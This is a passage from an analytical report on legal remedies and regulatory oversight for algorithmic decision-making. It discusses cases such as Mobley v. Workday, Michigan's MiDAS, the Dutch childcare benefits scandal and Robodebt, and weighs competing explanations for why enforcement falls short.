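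A person or organisation needs no personal stake to complain under Article 85, according to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded*. A trade union could therefore complain on behalf of applicants who do not know that software ranked them. The act gives the complainant no right to compensation. Its preamble states that EU and national law "already provide effective remedies" (AI Act Service Desk, *Recital 170*).

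Complainants must also find the right office. The Future of Privacy Forum reported in summer 2026 that several EU countries had not yet appointed authorities for some AI systems, although *AI Agents Under EU Law* had counted designated authorities in all 27 member states earlier that year. Only a few countries had told the Commission which office would serve as their single point of contact.

The European consumer organisation BEUC argues that a right to complain is of little use to people who lack the facts to support a complaint. Its paper *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) recommends that people first get an explanation and then complain if it suggests a violation. BEUC wants companies to explain significant decisions without waiting for a request, and to give reasons within a short deadline when they refuse.

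The second proposal would cost little. The first would require the insurer to explain 392 rejections for one vacancy. The insurer would probably use software to write the explanations, and many might contain the same vague paragraph. Still, an applicant who receives a vague explanation at least learns that she can ask for a better one.

### A phone contract for €10 a month

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22, the Court of Justice of the European Union considered how much a company must explain. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman, identified as CK, a contract for €10 a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had automatically assessed her as a poor risk.

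CK complained to Austria's data protection authority, which ordered the credit agency to explain its assessment. The agency went to court and invoked trade secrets. It had told CK only that it gave certain socio-demographic data equal weight, and had sent her a score that showed very good credit. In October 2019 a federal court found that the agency had violated the GDPR, and that decision became final.

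CK still got no explanation. The city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the judgment, held that the agency had done enough, although the agency had sent nothing new since then. CK sued again. The Vienna court appointed an expert, who thought that she needed the formula, the value the agency had assigned to each of her characteristics, and a list of other people's scores from the surrounding year to check the agency's answer. In February 2022 the court asked the EU's Court of Justice what the GDPR required.

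They answered three years later that people have a genuine right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. The person must be able to understand the explanation, so a complex formula or a detailed description of every step does not satisfy this right. It may be enough to tell her how different data would have changed the result. For example, the agency might write that her score was 46, that the operator required 50, and that she would have scored 53 if she had lived at her address for three years instead of one.

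The court also ruled that a company cannot refuse an explanation just by claiming that it would reveal trade secrets or other people's data. The company must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. The court found an Austrian rule that generally denied access when it would reveal a business secret incompatible with the GDPR.

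Letting a judge examine a formula without publishing it is a sensible answer to vendors who fear that competitors will copy their models. But CK, who cannot see the material, may then have to rely on the judge to notice an error in it.

The ruling came more than five years after CK first won in court, and it sent the case back to Vienna. At €10 a month, a two-year contract would have cost her €240. Few people would litigate that long over so little, though companies across the EU now have to follow the rule her case produced.

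### Who has to prove what

Someone who understands a decision may still be unable to prove that it was unlawful or that it harmed her. In 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make such proof easier in claims based on a company's fault. The directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. If a claimant proved that a company had breached a duty of care, the court could in some circumstances have presumed that the breach influenced the system's output. The claimant would still have had to prove that the output harmed her.

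The Commission dropped the proposal from its work programme in February 2025, and Bauer notes that no replacement is planned. The revised Product Liability Directive remains, and member states must apply it from 9 December 2026 to products sold after that date. It treats software as a product and does not require the claimant to show that the manufacturer was careless. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the manufacturer withholds it. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that her account is likely. The manufacturer can rebut these presumptions.

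The directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost private data, but not discrimination or purely financial loss. It could help a patient who received an overdose from an infusion pump, but it won't help a rejected job applicant.

| Route in the EU | What the claimant must prove | Help with the proof | Can a rejected applicant use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Liability Directive (withdrawn) | Fault, and harm from the output | Disclosure; a presumed link between the fault and the output | She might have, depending on national law |
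| Revised Product Liability Directive | Defect, damage and a causal link | Disclosure; presumptions of defect and causation | No |
| GDPR, Article 82 | A violation, damage and a causal link | The company must prove that it was not responsible | Yes, including for distress |
| Equality law | Facts that suggest discrimination | The employer must then prove that there was none | Yes |

Equality law is probably her best route, but the first step is hard without other applicants' results. In *Meister* (2012), the Court of Justice held that a rejected applicant has no right to learn whether the employer hired someone else or on what criteria. But a national court may count an employer's refusal to disclose anything as one sign of discrimination.

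### *Mobley v. Workday*

The leading American case is about whether a company that sells hiring software can be liable for discrimination. Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's software, and that all of them rejected him. He sent one application at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection less than an hour later. Another application was for a job at Hewlett Packard much like the one he was already doing there on contract.

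Mobley sued in February 2023, and Judge Rita Lin dismissed his first complaint for lack of detail. He tried again, arguing that anti-discrimination law applied to Workday as an employment agency, an agent of the employers, or an indirect employer. Lin rejected the employment agency theory.

The agency theory succeeded in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024). The relevant statutes define "employer" to include an employer's agents, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California reasoned that employers cannot escape liability by delegating hiring to someone else. Mobley alleged that employers had delegated hiring to Workday, whose website advertised software that could automatically reject applicants or move them forward. By this reasoning, a company that sells spreadsheet software is probably not an agent, because a recruiter who uses it to sort applicants does the screening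 herself.

Lin dismissed the claim that Workday meant to discriminate but let the disparate impact claim proceed, which requires no proof of intent. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that she relied on the number of rejections, their timing and the allegation that the training data was biased. At that stage she had to assume that Mobley's factual allegations were true.

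The number of Mobley's rejections is weaker evidence of discrimination than it looks. Employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, according to testimony reported by Dayton's BIN 1340 in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). That is about one offer for every 13 applications. At that rate, Mobley's chance of 100 straight rejections would have been less than one in 2,000. If he applied for competitive jobs and had a 3% chance of an offer each time, his chance of 100 straight rejections would have been about one in 21. Among millions of applicants, many will have such a run without any discrimination.

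In May 2025 Lin provisionally let people aged 40 and over join the age discrimination claim against Workday. In July she added applicants screened with HiredScore, a product Workday had acquired, and Workday had to identify the customers that used HiredScore's AI features. In March 2026 she ruled that job applicants, not just employees, can bring age claims based on disparate impact, as HR Dive reported. Claims under California law also survived, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*.

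More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. In September 2026 the plaintiffs also asked Lin to certify nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability. Workday filed its reply on 10 November, and Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises its arguments. The company says it made none of the hiring decisions and that each customer chooses whether to turn on the features and how to configure them. Rejected applicants described the same experiences at 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and at nearly 500 that had not.

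Workday also says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the 15,000 people. The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data Workday and others handed over do not include it. These may be good legal arguments, but applicants cannot see whether an employer switched on a scoring feature. Lin will hear both sides on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether Workday's tools discriminate.

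### Michigan's false fraud accusations

One completed American case concerns MiDAS, a system Michigan used from October 2013 to look for unemployment insurance fraud. It compared claimants' records with their employers' and, when they differed, could issue a fraud accusation without any official reviewing the file. The state demanded repayment plus a penalty of up to four times the amount, and took money from wages and tax refunds. Many people first heard of the accusation when the state took their money, because the agency had sent its questions to online accounts they no longer checked.

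Michigan later reviewed about 22,000 of the fully automated findings and concluded that 93% were wrong. Claimants had already sued in 2015, in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*. The state argued that they had missed the deadline, and the case could continue only after the Michigan Supreme Court ruled for the claimants in 2019. In 2022 the same court held that they could seek damages for violations of their constitutional right to due process. The state settled for $20 million that October, nine years after the system went into use.

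These claimants had an advantage over Mobley. Each had a letter or a bank statement that showed what the state had taken, and the state's own review showed that most of the accusations were false.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, parents could get childcare money in advance, and the tax authority later checked whether they had been entitled to it. The authority interpreted the law as all or nothing. For example, if a year of childcare cost €12,000, the state might pay €10,000 and the parents would owe €2,000. Parents who could prove payment of only €1,500 of their share had to return the full €10,000. The authority also labelled many parents as fraudsters or grossly negligent, which could deny them a payment plan, and families lost savings and homes.

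| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2013 | After a publicised fraud by a Bulgarian gang, the authority intensifies checks and introduces a risk-scoring model |
| 2014 | Its fraud team stops payments to about 300 families who used one childcare agency |
| March 2017 | An internal lawyer, Sandra Palmen, advises compensating those families; managers do not follow the advice |
| August 2017 | The National Ombudsman calls the treatment of 232 families disproportionately harsh and recommends compensation |
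| From 2018 | The newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws expose the affair |
| October 2019 | The Council of State, the highest court for such cases, abandons the all-or-nothing interpretation |
| July 2020 | The data protection authority finds the use of nationality in the risk model unlawful and discriminatory |
| December 2020 | A parliamentary inquiry condemns the officials, ministers, legislators and judges involved; the government promises victims €30,000 each |
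| January 2021 | The cabinet resigns |
| 2025 | The state has recognised about 40,000 parents as victims, and many are still waiting for full compensation |

A family that lost its benefit in 2014 waited about seven years for the first €30,000, and some families waited much longer for the rest.

The risk model was one of several causes. It learned from past cases to score how likely applications were to contain errors, and officials checked those with the highest scores. One of its indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the officials got no explanation of why a score was high. The model therefore influenced whom the authority investigated and made that selection discriminatory.

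But the size of the debts came from the strict interpretation of the law, not from the model, and that interpretation ruined people whether an algorithm or a tip had led officials to them. The 300 families of 2014 came under suspicion through their childcare agency, not a score. It is unclear how many of the 40,000 parents the model selected. Even an accurate and unbiased model would have sent parents into a system that reclaimed €10,000 over a missing €500.

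Parents, their lawyer Eva González Pérez, the ombudsman, journalists and two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, exposed the affair. They had to work around the authority, which gave parents incomplete or heavily blacked-out files. Parliament did not see Palmen's advice until October 2020. The Council of State had upheld the strict interpretation for years, even when lower courts objected, and later acknowledged that it had done so for too long.

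### Robodebt's averaging rule

Australia's Robodebt scheme did similar harm using a fixed rule rather than a learned model. From 2015 to 2019, the government took people's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights, and compared the result with the benefits they had received.

If someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits, the rule assigned her A$1,000 for every fortnight, including the 13 in which she earned nothing. She therefore appeared to have claimed too much and had to disprove the debt, often with payslips from years earlier. The government raised unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people.

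Terry Carney, a member of an administrative tribunal, ruled in 2017 that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The tribunal did not publish such decisions, and the government neither appealed nor changed the scheme. When Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court in 2019, the government recalculated it to zero before a judge could rule on the method. It did not concede that the method was unlawful until that November, in a separate case brought by Deanna Amato. Refunds and a class-action settlement followed in 2020, and in 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

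### Whether courts succeed where regulators fail

In these cases, lawsuits achieved results that administrative duties had not. They won money in Michigan and ended income averaging in Australia. In California, a judge made a vendor identify which customers used its AI features, while New York City's department relied mostly on complaints and received two in two years. Private lawsuits have also become more important in the United States since President Trump ordered federal agencies in April 2025 to end their inquiries into disparate impact, as Law360's *AARP Backs Disparate Impact Theory In AI Hiring Bias Suit* recounts.

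But lawsuits are slow, and a wrongful decision can do most of its damage before a judge hears the case. Michigan's claimants waited up to nine years for a settlement, and Mobley will have waited four for a decision on whether his case can proceed as a class action. Cost is as much of an obstacle as delay. A person with one rejection and no proof will rarely find a lawyer, so most of the applicants will probably never sue if Lin refuses to certify the classes. Colorado's new act doesn't give individuals a right to sue.

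The successful cases also don't represent the full range of harm. Benefit recipients knew that the state had taken their money, and tens of thousands had the same complaint, whereas rejected job applicants usually don't know what they lost or who else lost it. Defendants can make the successful cases even less representative by settling the strongest claims early, as Australia did when it erased Masterton's debt. Courts can also fail the people harmed, as they failed the Dutch parents who sued before 2019.

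Courts also depend on the records that regulations require. If the AI Act's logging and notice duties had applied to Workday and its customers since 2017, many of the 15,000 people in the age discrimination claim could show whether the software had scored them.

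## Competing explanations of why the gap persists

Missing records are only one explanation of the public oversight gap. Others are weak regulators, empty paperwork, lobbying and unworkable laws. Which explanation is right matters because a remedy for one cause may do nothing about another. Hiring more inspectors, for example, achieves little if they accept any document that looks complete.

### Control of the evidence

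Metcalf and colleagues emphasise that developers control most of what anyone knows about their systems. An employer decides for itself whether New York City's hiring law covers its tool, a Canadian department answers its own questionnaire, and most EU providers will assess their own products. Tech Policy Press's *Europe's Deregulatory Turn Puts the AI Act at Risk* objects that providers can remove their own systems from the high-risk category. It defends the duty to report serious incidents because the reports can reveal harm that earlier checks missed.

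If control of the evidence is the main problem, accountability should work best where outsiders have their own evidence. Michigan's benefit claimants could prove what the state had taken and won a settlement, while the applicants suing Workday are still arguing over whether its software scored them. Tax collection follows the same pattern. The US Internal Revenue Service estimates that Americans misreport about 1% of their wages, which employers also report to the agency, but more than half of the income that nobody else reports.

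Control of the evidence can explain why many violations never come to light, but not why officials overlook violations when they have good evidence. New York City's reviewers missed most of the potential violations that the state's auditors found at the same 32 companies. Australia's government kept averaging incomes for two years after a tribunal member had rejected the method.

### Weak regulators

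New York's department blamed a lack of money and expertise. In *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus*, Caroli points out that the EU's AI Act legally depends on national enforcement structures, which were not fully in place. She therefore considers the member states' delays "an even more substantial factor" in the act's troubles.

If this explanation is right, a better-equipped office will find more violations under the same law. The two reviews of the 32 New York companies come close to testing this, because different reviewers applied the same law to the same companies. The test is imperfect because the state's auditors were looking for the department's mistakes and nobody has confirmed all the violations they reported. Italy's data protection authority, which had inspectors and years of experience, found the failings in Foodinho's rider scores during its own inspections.

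When an office leaves its resources unused, that is evidence against the view that the gap persists because agencies lack resources. New York's department used neither its own review workbook nor the technical help available to it, which looks more like a management problem than a shortage. The department has since gained staff, so if it still brings no cases under the hiring law in the next year or two, lack of staff will be a much less convincing explanation.

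### Symbolic compliance

The sociologist Lauren Edelman found a different problem in American employment law. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination but was vague about what employers had to do to prevent it. According to *Working law*, a summary of her book by the Stanford research centre CASBS, this left managers to shape what the law meant in daily practice. Companies wrote antidiscrimination policies and set up grievance procedures and compliance offices. Many of these did little for women and minorities, but lawyers and judges came to treat their existence as proof that the employer obeyed the law. Edelman calls this symbolic compliance.

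In *When organizations rule*, Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011) tested the idea on a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. Judges increasingly inferred from an employer's policies that it had not discriminated, without checking whether the policies worked. They did this most when the plaintiff had little clout and when they had to rule on something they could not observe.

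*When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) used the same opinions to study who won. In one example, *Leopold v. Baccarat*, an employee accused her supervisor of harassment. The company's policy required her to complain first to that supervisor and did not promise to protect her from retaliation. The court acknowledged these defects but ruled for the company, saying that "any reasonable policy will do".

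By 1999, more than 35% of district court opinions accepted at least one such employer policy without examining it. Each policy accepted this way was associated with a drop of about two-thirds in the odds that the employee would win anything. An employee with an even chance of winning would then have a 25% chance. Her chance would have been about 23% if the judge had examined the policy and found it adequate, so an unexamined policy helped the employer almost as much.

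The policies may have swayed judges, or judges may have cited them to justify decisions they had already made. Krieger and colleagues doubt that the second possibility fully explains the association, which was strongest among liberal judges, who generally favour employees. The association also held when employers asked for judgment without a trial, a stage at which judges may not draw inferences against the employee.

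In AI regulation, symbolic compliance would mean that organisations produce more and more assessments, regulators accept them unread, and the systems stay the same. Some cases fit this description, such as a Canadian department that pasted the same answer repeatedly and still got the lowest impact level for its benefits tool. Colorado's first AI act would have written something similar into law by presuming that a deployer with the required paperwork had used reasonable care.

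In other cases, officials have checked more than the paperwork. The European Commission refused to accept a general management standard as proof of a sound quality system. In *SCHUFA*, the EU's Court of Justice considered how lenders actually used a credit score as well as who formally made the decision. Edelman's evidence also comes from American courts and ends in 1999. Nobody seems to have done a comparable study of AI regulators. Researchers could do one by sampling regulators' decisions and counting how often officials examined an assessment's content before accepting it.

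### Interest groups

The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have little at stake. Suppose a new duty would cost 50 software vendors €1 million each and be worth €20 to each of 5 million job applicants. The benefits would total €100 million, twice the costs. But each vendor could profitably spend several hundred thousand euros to defeat the duty, while hardly any applicant would give up a day's work for €20.

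Olson's argument predicts that legislators will weaken duties to suit organised companies, often before the public has seen any benefit. The EU's postponement and Colorado's repeal both fit, since neither set of duties had yet applied. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus* criticises the Commission for reopening the AI Act in the name of "simplification" instead of helping to implement it. In ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*, the policy scholar Philip Haynes reports that large technology companies lobbied for simpler rules and more time, while some civil society groups saw the changes as a retreat from hard-won rights.

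An analysis of public comments on New York City's draft rules, cited by Gerchick and colleagues, found that industry lobbying shaped the definition of a covered tool. The lobbying also helped keep the law focused on race and sex, leaving out disability, pregnancy and age.

But legislators may agree with lobbyists for reasons of their own. Haynes notes that Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, thought regulation was holding back industrial AI, and that most member states supported adjusting the timetable. The technical standards were in fact late. The same amendment banned AI systems that make intimate images of people without their consent, even though the victims, like job applicants, are scattered. Olson's followers can reply that scandals sometimes make up for poor organisation, but if they allow too many exceptions, no outcome could refute the theory.

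Stan (2026), in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*, reports that industry finds the EU's deregulation too slow, while digital-rights groups think it goes too far. These complaints are weak evidence of which side won, because both sides have an incentive to keep asking for more. Researchers could learn more by identifying where companies and civil society asked for opposite changes and counting how often the final text followed each side.

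### Overregulation

In Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo argues that the AI Act's main problems are in its design, and that later deadlines will not fix them. Standards are unfinished, and they are supposed to work across fields as different as health care and policing, so a standard that suits one field may be nearly meaningless in another. A manufacturer may need a notified body qualified under several EU laws, and few such bodies exist. Raposo thinks this complexity also hurts fundamental rights, because authorities will apply unclear rules inconsistently and the companies with the most lawyers will cope best.

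Raposo calls the Omnibus changes "more cosmetic than real", while AlgorithmWatch says they go "far beyond technical changes". They are judging different effects of the amendment. It left most of the act's design in place, which disappoints someone who wanted a simpler law, but it also delayed protection and reduced what the public can see.

CCIA, a technology trade association, makes a broader case in *AI Act Lacks Genuine Risk-Based Approach, Reveals New Study With Concrete Fixes* (2024), warning of legal uncertainty and unjustified costs. The statement is based on an analysis by the legal scholar Martin Ebers, whose more balanced article, *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, finds that the act regulates too much in some areas and too little in others, and that the EU can correct this with tools already in the act. Project DISCO, CCIA's policy blog, adds that several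 authorities may end up regulating the same application.

Some complaints about the AI Act are exaggerated. Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?* quotes an American entrepreneur who would not sell a personalised teaching tool in Europe because it "would soon be illegal". The act would classify such a tool as high-risk, which means extra duties but not a ban. Still, European pupils lose the product if the entrepreneur stays away.

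Evidence from New York's hiring law counts against overregulation as the main cause of the gap. If it were the main cause, organisations would obey short, clear duties, but Gerchick and colleagues usually could not find even the date an employer began using its tool, which takes one line to publish. Complicated AI laws also did not cause the false debts in Michigan and Australia. Raposo's argument about overregulation is much stronger for companies that sell biometric software in the EU, because they may not find the outside assessor they need.

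### Where the explanations agree and conflict

Most of these explanations are compatible. Lobbying can make a law's duties vague and keep its regulator's budget small. Companies then decide what the duties mean and produce the evidence themselves, and an overworked official accepts it. New York's hiring law has each of these problems to some degree.

The explanations conflict more over remedies. For each explanation, the table shows the remedy it supports and the popular measure that would probably fall short if that explanation fully accounted for the gap.

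| Main cause | Most promising remedy | Measure likely to disappoint |
|---|---|---|
| Control of the evidence | Access for outsiders | More inspectors who see only the company's own files |
| Weak regulators | More money and specialists | New duties that nobody has time to check |
| Symbolic compliance | Tests of results | More required documents |
| Interest groups | An organised voice for affected people | Detailed duties that start years later |
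| Overregulation | Fewer and clearer duties | Approval before every use |

The interest-group and overregulation explanations conflict most sharply. If lobbying is the main problem, cutting duties rewards it, but if the duties are unworkable, defending them all protects a law that few can follow. The two explanations still overlap on who benefits from complexity. The Good Lobby, which campaigns for fairer lobbying, says the largest companies are often best able to absorb compliance costs, unlike smaller competitors, researchers and civil society.

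Edelman and Raposo both blame vague laws for the gap. But Raposo wants duties that companies can realistically meet, whereas Edelman's research suggests judging companies by their results, and many would find good results harder to achieve than writing a policy.

### Prior approval

Green would make agencies justify a system and get approval before using it. Drug regulators have worked this way for decades. From 1938, American companies had to show that a new drug was safe, and they could sell it if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not object in time. After thalidomide caused severe birth defects, mainly in Europe, Congress in 1962 required proof that drugs also worked, and made companies wait for the FDA's approval. The agency then reviewed the drugs it had already allowed without requiring that proof. By 1984 it had found about 1,050 of some 3,400 products ineffective, after companies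 had sold them for years.

Approval also has drawbacks. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the new law had more than halved the number of new drugs each year and had cost patients more than it saved them. Other researchers attribute part of the decline to different causes. A drug company can recover the cost of long trials through a patent and years of sales, but a small vendor of hiring software usually cannot.

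Drug approval is also a poor model for regulating hiring software. A pill has the same chemistry in every hospital, but hiring software changes with each update, and its effects depend on the cutoff an employer chooses and on who applies. A regulator would therefore learn less from reviewing the software once than from reviewing a drug, and reviewing every update at every employer would overwhelm any regulator.

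Aviation shows that approval is only as reliable as the evidence behind it. The US Federal Aviation Administration certifies each aircraft model, but it had delegated much of the work on the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees. Two of the planes crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. A congressional investigation found that Boeing had withheld important information from the agency. Authorities around the world grounded the plane within days of the second crash. Hiring software would not be withdrawn so quickly, because wrongly rejecting an applicant causes no visible accident.

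The AI Act has a voluntary alternative, the regulatory sandbox, in which a company develops and tests a system under an authority's supervision. Raposo doubts that many companies will join. A participant that follows the plan in good faith is safe from administrative fines, but it remains liable for any harm it causes and gets no financial benefit. The Omnibus gave member states until August 2027 to open their first sandbox.

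### Auditors that a regulator appoints

The best evidence on appointed auditors comes from factories in Gujarat, India. Plants there with high pollution potential had to submit a yearly audit, and each chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment, run with the state regulator, that changed these rules for a random half of 473 plants. For two years, those plants had to accept a randomly assigned auditor, paid from a central fund. The fund initially paid a flat 45,000 rupees per audit. Other plants reported paying roughly 24,000, which was too little to cover proper measurements. Independent engineers repeated 20% of the measurements without warning. In the second year, auditors were paid according to their accuracy, from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate to 52,500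 for the most accurate.

Under the old rules, 29% of audit readings falsely showed that a plant met the pollution standard, and many were suspiciously just below the limit. The new rules reduced false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules and reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the improvement did not come from better firms joining the scheme.

The plants also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, but almost all of the drop came from the worst polluters. The share of readings that met the standard rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. Duflo and colleagues think this is because the regulator rarely used serious penalties against plants just over the limit, so better information changed behaviour mainly where such a penalty was likely. The regulator threatened closure or cut off power in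 more than 70% of its actions against plants at over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of its actions against plants just above it.

The researchers introduced the reforms as a package, so they could not fully separate the effects of assignment, pay and rechecks. Two years may also be too short for auditors and inspectors to start colluding. The researchers tentatively put the cost at $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300.

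New York could copy much of this. If a bias audit costs $2,000 and the city repeats one in five, the rechecks add about $400 per audit. Repeating a calculation is easier than sampling wastewater, as long as the second auditor gets the complete data. But some questions about fairness have no single right answer to score an auditor against. About 30% of plants also submitted no audit, with or without the reform, and New York's employers can likewise avoid an appointed auditor by deciding that the law does not cover their tool.

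Audits can run late when there are too few auditors, as has happened in English local government. A central body appoints auditors for nearly all councils, so most councils cannot choose a lenient one. Yet only five of 467 local bodies had their audited accounts for 2022–23 by the September 2023 deadline, partly because audit firms lacked staff. Central appointment removes a conflict of interest, but enough auditors must still be trained and paid.

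### Access for researchers and journalists

Outsiders can sometimes produce evidence without the company's help. The economists Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 of the largest US employers and found a pattern that no single applicant could have discovered. Applications with distinctively Black names were 2.1 percentage points less likely to get a response than those with distinctively white names, and about a fifth of the companies accounted for nearly half of the gap.

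Such tests measure an employer's whole hiring process, so they do not show whether the software or a recruiter caused the gap. They are also legally risky, because many job sites forbid fake accounts. Researchers who wanted to test hiring sites for discrimination went to court, and in 2020 a federal judge in Washington ruled that breaking a site's terms of service is not in itself a crime under the main US hacking law. A company may still sue for breach of contract, however. Legislators could protect researchers who test for discrimination and handle the data responsibly.

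The EU has gone further for social media. Under the Digital Services Act, approved researchers have been able to request internal data from the largest platforms since October 2025. That December, the Commission fined X €120 million, in part for obstructing researchers' access to public data. Similar rules would be harder to enforce in hiring, because thousands of employers hold applicants' records, while these rules cover a few dozen very large services.

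Workers can also use their data rights to collect evidence. Uber drivers have used GDPR access requests to defend their rights as workers, according to *Digitaler Omnibus*, a collection by the German news site Netzpolitik. The collection also reports on a European Trade Union Institute study that concludes proposed changes to the GDPR would weaken employees' data protection rights. EU governments agreed on their negotiating position on the changes in October 2026, so the EU may restrict one of the few sources of evidence that companies do not control.

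### A say for the people affected

People who take part in oversight have less power than it may seem if they cannot see the evidence or compel a response. The economist Benjamin Olken tested this in about 600 Indonesian villages that were building roads with public money. In some, he had officials encourage more residents to attend meetings where project leaders accounted for their spending. In others, he raised the chance of a government audit from 4% to 100%. The audits cut missing spending by about eight percentage points, while greater participation had little effect on average.

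Rejected applicants cannot see their scores the way villagers can see whether the road exists, so public meetings about AI would probably achieve even less unless participants had access to test results and someone to help interpret them.

German works councils, which employees elect, have more power. Since 1972, employers have needed the council's agreement to introduce technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. If the two sides cannot agree, a conciliation board decides. Since 2021, a council that has to assess AI can bring in an expert at the employer's expense. This addresses the interest-group problem by giving scattered employees an organised representative with a right to object. But the council represents current employees. Job applicants, such as the woman in 212th place, have no vote, and current employees may not mind a tool that keeps out competitors for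 their jobs.

### Fewer duties with stronger enforcement

Some evidence supports concentrating on a few measurable duties. Krieger and colleagues cite research on which employment policies increased the number of women and minorities in management. Agreements with the federal government that set goals and timetables worked, because employers had to answer for the results. Diversity training, diversity evaluations and networking programmes did little, and some may have harmed minorities.

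A similar approach to hiring software might replace several required documents with one test of selection rates at the employer's real cutoff, followed by an inspection. These requirements would be harder to satisfy with paperwork. But a target for one number encourages employers to manipulate it, for example by changing who counts as an applicant, and the test could miss disabled people or anyone else it does not cover.

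Another duty worth keeping would require vendors to give regulators their customer lists, much as employers report wages to tax authorities. Inspectors would then know which employers to visit. Employers report wages partly to deduct them from their own taxes, but vendors gain nothing by exposing their customers, so regulators would have to penalise missing reports.

Some tedious duties also need to remain. An investigator cannot calculate selection rates if nobody kept the logs, and a small company may need written instructions to use a tool properly. Raposo's argument supports removing duplicate assessments and clarifying the rest, but it does not support reducing the records companies keep.

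Replacing legal duties with stronger enforcement is harder politically than it is to design, because legislators can repeal a duty in one vote, while stronger enforcement needs a budget every year. Colorado, for example, cut its duties in 2026 but left enforcement to a single office. Legislators could reduce the risk of losing duties without gaining enforcement by hiring and funding inspectors first, and removing duties only once inspections have begun.
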